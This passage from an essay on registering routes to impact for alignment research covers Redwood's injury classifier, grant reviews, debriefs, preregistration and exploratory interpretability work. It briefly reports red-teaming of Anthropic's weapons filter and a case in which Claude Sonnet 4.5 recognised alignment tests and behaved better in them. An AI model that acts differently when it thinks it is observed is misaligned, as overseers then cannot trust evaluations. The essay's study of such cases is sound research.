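Ziegler and colleagues could not detect a reduction in the random failure rate from adversarial training, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. If the true rates were 0.0030% and 0.0022%, detecting the difference reliably would take more than six million outputs from each classifier.

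Redwood was also unsure which failures to count. It initially excluded cases where the story-writing model didn't seem to understand that someone had been hurt, but had no firm rule for judging this. The choice of prompts mattered too, because fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. A team can avoid most of these problems by writing one sentence like this: "By 31 May 2022, ten contractors with our best tools spend 100 hours attacking the classifier and find no continuation that three independent readers all consider an obvious injury." Redwood had planned something similar, a public bounty for unsafe outputs once it no longer knew of any, but it never reached that point.

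Developers now use classifiers to stop models from helping people make weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that outside testers had attacked an early version of its filter for more than 3,000 hours without finding one technique that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version also refused many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public, a participant found a technique that worked on every question within a week. This suggests that filters have become much harder to beat, although people can still beat them. This progress would count towards Redwood's route only if the developers had drawn on Redwood's work. A reviewer would have to ask them, since they could have taken the same approach from the large older literature on adversarial training.

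### A review of 23 grants

An outsider can also review many projects at once. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews two rounds of grants from a fund that mainly supports work on risks from advanced technology. The larger round gave $875,150 to 21 grantees (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). By then, at least two years had passed, so most grantees had had time to produce something. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the rest into five groups.

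| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

At least 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, met expectations. If the six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the share would be 74%. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants. He was disappointed by the rate at first, but noted that it could mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. This matters to researchers who complain that reviews make ambitious work look bad.

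These figures are rough. Sempere aimed for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time, so he searched only Google and two forums and consulted few other people. He first suspected that grantees with nothing online had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also sometimes found the fund's published reasoning hard to follow. With a registered statement for each grant, he would have known what the grantees expected, what to look for, and whom to ask.

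The grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI safety shows that a project can get a good grade in such a review while its value remains uncertain. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the $39,000 grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors or changed society in some broader way, and he could not tell whether they had. An early link in the route to impact held, but the later ones had no observables.

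When reviewing a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, Sempere relied mostly on the organiser's account. The organiser said that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. This implies that the centre would have closed without the money, but the organiser had more reason than anyone to say so.

Sempere kept his notes on most individual grantees private, though he shared them with some of the fund's members, and some found them at least somewhat useful. He worried that people whose risky projects had failed would feel worse, and that a mistake on his part could do them disproportionate harm. These worries are a good reason to let a team see the draft review and to print its reply beside the marks. Agreeing to publication before the project starts also helps, because then no team has to wonder why it was picked for review.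 If a funder still can't publish individual reviews, it can publish the counts, including how many projects it couldn't assess.

### What teams learn from debriefs

A review can also help the team do better next time. The best evidence for this comes from *debriefs*, or after-action reviews, in which participants discuss a recent exercise or event and work out what to change. The US Army has used them for decades. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the research for child welfare agencies, lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what did happen, what went well and why, and what could improve. A team with a registered statement already has a written answer to the first question.

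*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs, which typically lasted only 18 minutes, improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The paper describes the 0.67 gain as an improvement of about 25%, but that figure seems to be a change in percentile rank. A gain of that size would move an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, and the paper's other percentages follow the same pattern.

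Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies. This average covers more than task performance, including what QIC-WD lists as knowledge, teamwork, and attitudes such as confidence. A team may feel more confident after a debrief without doing better work, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found larger gains in studies with subjective ratings (1.07) than in those with objective measures (0.58).

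These effects are large for an exercise that takes so little effort, but many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, and the conditions were very different from those of an alignment project. Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from simulations. Participants could usually try a similar task again soon, whereas an alignment team may wait two years to learn whether a developer used its method, and its next project may be about something else.

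Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also left out sessions that mainly served to judge people, such as performance appraisals. They argue that people who fear punishment share less information and become defensive. Their results therefore support a private conversation aimed at learning, but provide little evidence about a published review that could affect the next grant. The invented team should hold the private conversation separately from the published review. In October 2027, the researchers could meet for an hour without the reviewer or the funder and keep their notes to themselves.

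Researchers probably don't need an outside expert to run the review meeting. Debriefs with a facilitator did better in the 2013 analysis, but only two samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur, who had more studies, found that teams did best when they led the session themselves and focused on the whole team's performance. Objective records, such as a video of the exercise, also helped. For researchers, the nearest equivalents are the statement, its amendments and a dated log of decisions, which make it harder to misremember what everybody expected.

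### Reviews that mislead

Researchers who review their own work have a reason to be generous. Redwood's review shows that they can also be frank, although several people outside its team gave detailed feedback on the draft. Outside reviewers are hard to find in a small field, as the five grants that Sempere excluded suggest. If two teams review each other, each has a reason to be kind. A funder could instead arrange its teams in a ring, where the first reviews the second, the second reviews the third, and so on until the last reviews the first, so that no two teams review each other.

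A review that comes too early mostly measures whether the team finished its research. If developers adopt a method at an even rate over the three years after a project ends, a review at nine months will count only a quarter of the eventual adoptions. Funders like early reviews because they have to decide about renewals. This is reasonable as long as they mark the later links "not yet due" and return to them.

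Reviewing only successes makes a whole field look more successful than it is. Suppose a funder supports 60 projects and six of them reach their last link. If 90% of the successful teams publish a review but only 20% of the others do, readers will see about 16 reviews, about five of them of successes. The success rate will look like 33% when it is 10%. The funder can prevent this by listing every project whose review is due and showing which reviews are missing. If it can't afford to review every project, it should choose some at random.

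A failed link is also easy to reword, often for reasons that sound sensible. Redwood wrote that it could have counted only vividly described injuries, because a model could miss a subtle one through simple misunderstanding. That might well have been a better test for alignment. However, the final classifier's two misses on random text were both ambiguous or indirect. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" the last time they met. Under the narrower definition, the same classifier would have had no misses in that test. Redwood presented this definition only as something it could have done differently, and did not revise its original result. To guard against a team rewording a link to hide a failure, a reviewer can copy the links from the dated statement into the review form before opening the team's final report.

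## Whether registration penalizes exploratory work

A team can state its route to impact only if it has some idea of what it will find. The invented team knew from the start that it wanted a method for detecting hidden flaws, so it could name the developers who might use one. Other researchers begin with much less, perhaps an odd behaviour in a new model or a suspicion that everyone is measuring the wrong thing. *Exploratory work* is research to find out which questions or methods are worth pursuing, before there is a definite claim to test.

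Registration could harm exploratory work in four ways. A team may have no route to impact to state, may choose a project because its route is easy to state, may ignore a surprising result that doesn't fit the route it registered, or may look incompetent when an ambitious idea fails.

### Work that has no route yet

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its projects, often by starting from a theory of change. A commenter named Richard objected that such reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He offered a version of the claim that he called provocative, which is that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories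 would change the world before inventing them.

Exploratory work recently helped with an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the part of the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began with somebody wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

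Lindsey's team had an advantage that most researchers lack. It belonged to the company auditing the model, so anything useful it found had an obvious user. A university group with the same curiosity would have had to persuade a developer to listen. Newton and Darwin are also unusual, because we remember them for having succeeded. Other people were probably just as curious for just as long about things that led nowhere, so we can't infer from these two examples how often curiosity succeeds.

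But the objection is a good reason not to make a team invent a route to impact. A team that needs the money will write something plausible, and a reviewer will later waste several days assessing it. "No route yet" is a more useful entry. The team can still say what it wants to find out, how much it will spend and when it will decide whether to continue.

When stating a route to impact, researchers can also describe how the work might do harm. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that curiosity was a main driver of the AI progress that created the risk, and worried that safety researchers who follow their curiosity without enough strategic thought could make things worse.

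### Choosing whatever is easy to state

Suppose one project has a 60% chance of a benefit worth 1 unit, and another has a 5% chance of a benefit worth 40. The expected benefit is 0.6 units for the first and 2 for the second. But a reviewer who counts how many links in each project's route to impact held will usually be more impressed by the first team, and researchers who expect to be judged this way will propose more projects like the first.

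Scoring teams on their forecasts rather than their outcomes removes some of this pressure. A team that honestly gives its project a 5% chance of success has an expected Brier score of 0.048, compared with 0.24 for a team that honestly gives 60% (lower is better), so admitting that a project is a long shot doesn't hurt the team's score. But these scores don't measure how much each project was worth, so a team proposing a long shot has to explain in its statement why success would matter so much.

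The closest evidence on whether advance review makes researchers timid comes from *registered reports*. In this format, a journal reviews the research question and methods before data collection and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed plan. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues that compared 29 published registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers shared a lead author with a registered report, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each of 353 researchers read one paper of each kind, in random order, and rated both on 19 criteria, giving some of the ratings before seeing the results.

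The registered reports did better on average on all 19 criteria, by a mean of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The differences were substantial for rigour and overall quality, but only 0.13 for novelty (95% interval −0.24 to 0.49) and 0.22 for creativity (−0.14 to 0.58). *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises this as no difference in novelty or creativity. The intervals are compatible with a small disadvantage, but a large one seems unlikely, at least among published papers.

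The study has limits even within psychology and neuroscience. Nobody assigned papers to the two formats at random, as Errington acknowledges, and the Center for Open Science promotes the format it was evaluating. The study also couldn't include projects that researchers never proposed because they were too hard to describe in advance. This is a bigger problem for routes to impact, because the question here is about those projects.

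Journals also promise to publish a registered report even if its hypothesis turns out to be false, whereas a team whose route fails may lose its next grant. A funder could make a similar promise by announcing beforehand that it will decide renewals on the quality of the question and the honesty of the review, not on how many links in the route held.

### Following a surprise

Three months into a project, a team that promised a tool for auditors may notice something more important. If the team will be judged against its original statement, it may keep building the tool anyway.

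Psychologists have had the same argument about preregistration. Supporters often describe a preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", a phrase quoted in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024). *Registered Reports Guidelines* also gives authors "complete flexibility" to run exploratory analyses that they didn't register. On this view, researchers can still explore, and registration lets readers tell which results they planned to look for.

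In practice, researchers usually depart from their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) looked at every article that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These articles had 38 plans, of which 27 were accessible and detailed enough to compare with the published study. Two raters checked six aspects of each study, including its sample size, its rules for excluding data and its statistical analysis. Two of the 27 studies followed their plan on all six aspects, one disclosed every departure, and the other 24 left at least one departure undisclosed.

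Neuroscience has a similar record. Peter Clayson's team analyzed 92 published studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain and found that 15 had fully followed their registration, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he doesn't think they were dishonest.

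These figures suggest that undisclosed departures from the plan are a bigger problem than following it too rigidly. But they don't show that researchers feel free to pursue a major surprise, because many of the departures were minor. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and disclosed it. Adding a child is much easier than telling a funder that the project's purpose has changed.

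The problem may also be smaller for routes to impact than for analysis plans. A psychology study has dozens of details that can change, and Claesen and colleagues had more trouble comparing plans with papers because authors often described the same variable in different words in each. A route with four links and four dates is easier to check. But readers can compare a psychology paper with its plan on the day the paper appears, while a route may change years after the research ends, when nobody is checking it.

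A plan that researchers can adjust no longer controls how often their tests produce false positives, as *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* points out. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) offers a partial solution for statistical tests. It treats a departure from the plan as a form of selective reporting, in which the decision to report a result may depend on the data, and corrects the statistics accordingly. Nobody has a comparable formula for routes to impact. The nearest equivalent is the rule that an amendment must say what results the team had already seen, which at least lets a reviewer judge how much to discount a later success.

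Some critics doubt that a plan is needed at all. Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, argues that preregistration provides only "historical transparency", a view of what researchers originally planned, and asks whether this adds anything to being open about the research as it now stands. Claesen and colleagues' own study gives his argument some support. They called it exploratory and didn't preregister it, but they listed the choices they had changed, such as dropping two of the eight items they had first used to compare plans with papers. Readers can judge the study quite well from that list, though they must trust that it is complete. A dated log, written as the work proceeds, would reduce the need for trust without requiring the team to predict anything.

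A fixed purpose can also leave plenty of room to explore. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted to control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from the training data. They tested this by training a model on data in which every example contained such a cue and trying to stop the model from learning it, without changing the data. They tried several methods and datasets that didn't work before they found one that did, but their purpose stayed the same. A registered statement for this project would have needed almost no amendments, because none of its links had to mention a particular method.

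### Making ambitious work look bad

Critics of Redwood's injury classifier wrote that its failure was unsurprising because attempts at similar defences had failed for almost a decade. A researcher who had advised Redwood on follow-up work replied that the critics' way of evaluating research "would make any ambitious research program look bad, especially early on". The adviser argued that after any ambitious project fails, someone can tell an equally convincing story about why it was bound to fail. People had also predicted failure for many of the adviser's own most successful projects. The critics answered that they had meant to criticise how Redwood carried out the project, not its choice of problem, and rewrote that part of their post.

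Registered probabilities protect well against this kind of hindsight. If a team wrote down a 5% chance of success before it started, a failure doesn't show that the team was naive. And if an outsider gave the same project 4% in advance, a critic can't plausibly claim that every sensible person would have said zero.

A funder also needs to look at many ambitious projects before it draws conclusions from their failure. Suppose it supports 30 independent projects like the long shot above, each with a 5% chance of a benefit worth 40 units. Together they are worth 60 units on average, compared with 18 for 30 of the safe projects, but there is a 21% chance that all 30 will fail. With 60 projects, that chance falls to 5%. A funder that cuts whatever hasn't worked at each annual review could easily abandon its best programme.

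Widespread registration would probably make a field look less successful too. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies that tested hypotheses. Of the registered reports, 44% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary studies. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports suffer less from publication bias, false positives or both. Authors may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that included ordinary preregistrations alongside registered reports. These found smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%.

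A donor might well conclude that an alignment team that registers ten routes to impact and reports one success is worse at its job than other teams, though it would be silly to conclude the same about psychologists who write registered reports. That judgment would hurt ambitious teams most, which is another reason for a funder to ask all its grantees to state their routes.

The psychology figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in alignment. Registered reports reveal failures because the journal has promised to publish them, whereas a team whose route has failed can neglect to publish a review. A failed link in a route can also be less informative than a failed hypothesis, because it may only show that a developer was short of staff that year.

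The adviser who defended Redwood's ambition was less happy with how long the follow-up work took. Redwood spent several months on simpler versions of the problem and made less progress than it wanted before it stopped. It lost a few weeks of that time to a difficulty that other researchers already knew about. The adviser thought that after one or two months, Redwood should have been able to decide whether to stop. An ambitious project can therefore fail for respectable reasons and still have gone on for too long, and a reviewer can check whether it has gone on too long much sooner than whether its reasons for failing were respectable.

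### DeepMind's limits on exploration

The DeepMind team has rules that address this problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* separates focused projects, which start from a theory of change, from exploratory projects, which follow the researchers' curiosity. For exploratory projects it recommends roughly these steps:

1. Start in a setting that seems useful from several points of view, such as real cases of deception by deployed models.
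2. Set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive.
3. Stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is.
4. When time runs out, look for a *proxy task*, which is a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal that matters for future ones.
5. If no such task turns up, move on. A team that wants to continue anyway should set a second time limit and not extend again.

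How short a time limit should be depends on how quickly a team can recognise a good idea. Suppose a team has ten weeks and many ideas, each with a 10% chance of being good. If it spends five weeks on each of two ideas, and five weeks are always enough to recognise a good one, it has a 19% chance of finding one. If it spends two weeks on each of five ideas, and two weeks are also always enough, the chance rises to 41%. The shorter limit is still better if two weeks are enough to recognise more than about two in five of the good ideas. Two weeks won't be enough in areas where a single experiment takes a month, and the DeepMind team agrees that the limit should then be longer.

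Researchers can choose the proxy task after a project begins. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but hadn't learned when to. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody had planned this test when the project began, but it could have failed, so its success is evidence for their explanation.

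A researcher who chooses a task to fit an insight they already have could try ten tasks, find one that works and present it as the obvious test. This is the same problem as with the twenty routes. A team can mostly prevent it by writing down each prediction before running the test and reporting every test it tried.

The team bases these rules on its own experience. For example, it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt that it had learned little in the first six months from improving technical measures, but far more from practical tests. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't include a comparison with a similar team that explored without limits.

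Lindsey's team at Anthropic works differently. In one project, it spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot presents to users. The researchers eventually found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character, and only then arrived at a concrete test, which was whether strengthening the pattern makes the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because the group gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow, advantages it thinks few of its readers share. A funder can allow for such differences by letting each team choose its own time limit, as long as the team does so before the work begins.

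Other critics worry more about the tests than the time limits. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses the approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and a metric will end up pursuing only the metric. An observable in a registered statement could have the same effect, which is one reason to leave observables out until a team knows what it is trying to achieve.

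The team also takes seriously the objection that the most important insights are unpredictable and come from undirected exploration. Its members agree that some fraction of the field should do this work but disagree about how much. They expect there is already too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. Neither side has offered data on how often undirected alignment research has produced useful results. Dated records of exploratory projects, including unsuccessful ones, would help settle the disagreement.

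### Registering a question instead of a route

A funder can keep such records without asking exploratory teams for a route. The table lists three ways to do this, which work well together.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Left open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a question | The question, the budget and a date for deciding whether to continue | Methods, results and the route to impact | The question may be too vague to answer |
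| Require a route only when a project grows | The amount of time or money at which the team owes a full statement | Everything before that point | A team may split a large project into small ones |
| Reserve a share of the fund | The size of the share and what the funder expects from it | Which questions the teams explore | Nobody knows the right share |

The question a team registers should have at least two possible answers that would lead the team to do different things. In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann divides the work on tools into four "guiding questions", one of which is how people and AI can collaborate effectively on writing and reviewing formal artifacts, such as mathematical specifications. That question is good for inviting proposals, but a team that registered it could call almost any result an answer. A team could instead ask whether reviewers find more planted errors in a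 specification when they see it as a diagram than when they see it as text. If they don't, the team can stop working on diagrams.

Requiring a research plan only once a project grows also keeps the paperwork in proportion to the work. MATS estimates that a plan takes five to eight hours to write. That is 6% to 10% of the working time of one person exploring an idea for two weeks, but less than 0.2% for three people working for nine months. A sensible threshold for requiring a plan might be six months of one person's time or £50,000, whichever comes first. To discourage teams from splitting projects to stay below it, the funder can add up all the time and money a team has spent on the same question.

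If a funder reserves part of its budget for exploratory work, that work doesn't have to compete with projects that have a clear route to impact. Some funders already accept a vague case when the project looks good enough, but applicants can't tell in advance how much money is available on those terms. Suppose a fund with £1 million a year sets aside 20%, enough for eight explorations at £25,000 each. If each has a 10% chance of leading to a project worth funding in full, the chance that at least one does is 57% in the first year and 92% over three years. The funder can register this expectation for the whole group. If none of the 24 explorations has led to such a project after three years, the funder should suspect that its estimate was too high or that it is choosing the wrong questions.

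All three designs give teams a reason to call their work exploratory when it isn't. A team that already knows which developer it hopes to persuade, and when, has a route and should state it. The funder can check by asking whether the team would be disappointed if nobody outside research used the result within two years.

### A registration for three months of exploration

Nobody knows why the invented team's method missed 12 of the 60 flawed test models. If the missed flaws have something in common, a developer that relied on the method would keep releasing models with that kind of flaw. Two of the researchers decide to spend three months investigating why the method missed them before they consider another full project. They don't know what they will find or who would use it, so they register the following on 3 January 2028.

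| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the method miss 12 of the 60 flawed models? |
| What the answer could change | If the missed flaws share a feature, we may build a test for it. If we find no shared feature, we will stop work on the method. |
| Budget | Two people for 13 weeks, and at most £40,000 including computing |
| Exploration | Up to five ideas, for two weeks each. We write down each idea on the day we start it. |
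| Outside check | Every second Friday, a researcher from another group asks us what the main idea is and whether we should drop it. |
| Test | By 13 March, we name one feature. A colleague then trains ten new flawed models with the feature and ten without. The explanation passes if the method misses at least four more models in the first group. |
| Decision date | On 31 March, we stop, extend once by up to four weeks, or write a full statement for a larger project. |
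| Route to impact | None yet |
| Chance that we write a full statement | 25% |
| Possible harm | The answer could help someone hide a flaw from auditors. An outside reader checks the report before we publish it. |
| Surprises | If we find something more important, we may change the question. We record the date, the reason and what we had seen. |
| Report | By 30 April, we publish the log, including the ideas that led nowhere. |

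The new models are important because, with only 12 missed models to study for ten weeks, two people will almost certainly find a feature that most of them share, whether or not it has anything to do with the method. If the method misses 20% of flawed models regardless of the feature, the explanation has about a 2% chance of passing the test. If the method misses 70% of flawed models with the feature and 10% of those without it, the explanation has about a 92% chance of passing.

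These figures hold only if the team tests a single explanation. If it tested all five ideas on separate sets of models and reported the best result, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would rise to about 11%. The researchers can therefore explore as freely as they like, as long as they choose one explanation before the colleague trains the new models.

In May, a reviewer checks whether the team kept to its budget, made its decision on time, ran the test as described and published the whole log. The reviewer does not mark the team down if the explanation failed or the project ended in March. A team that found nothing and stopped on the agreed date has done what it registered, and the next group to study those 12 models can read in the log which ideas the team tried.
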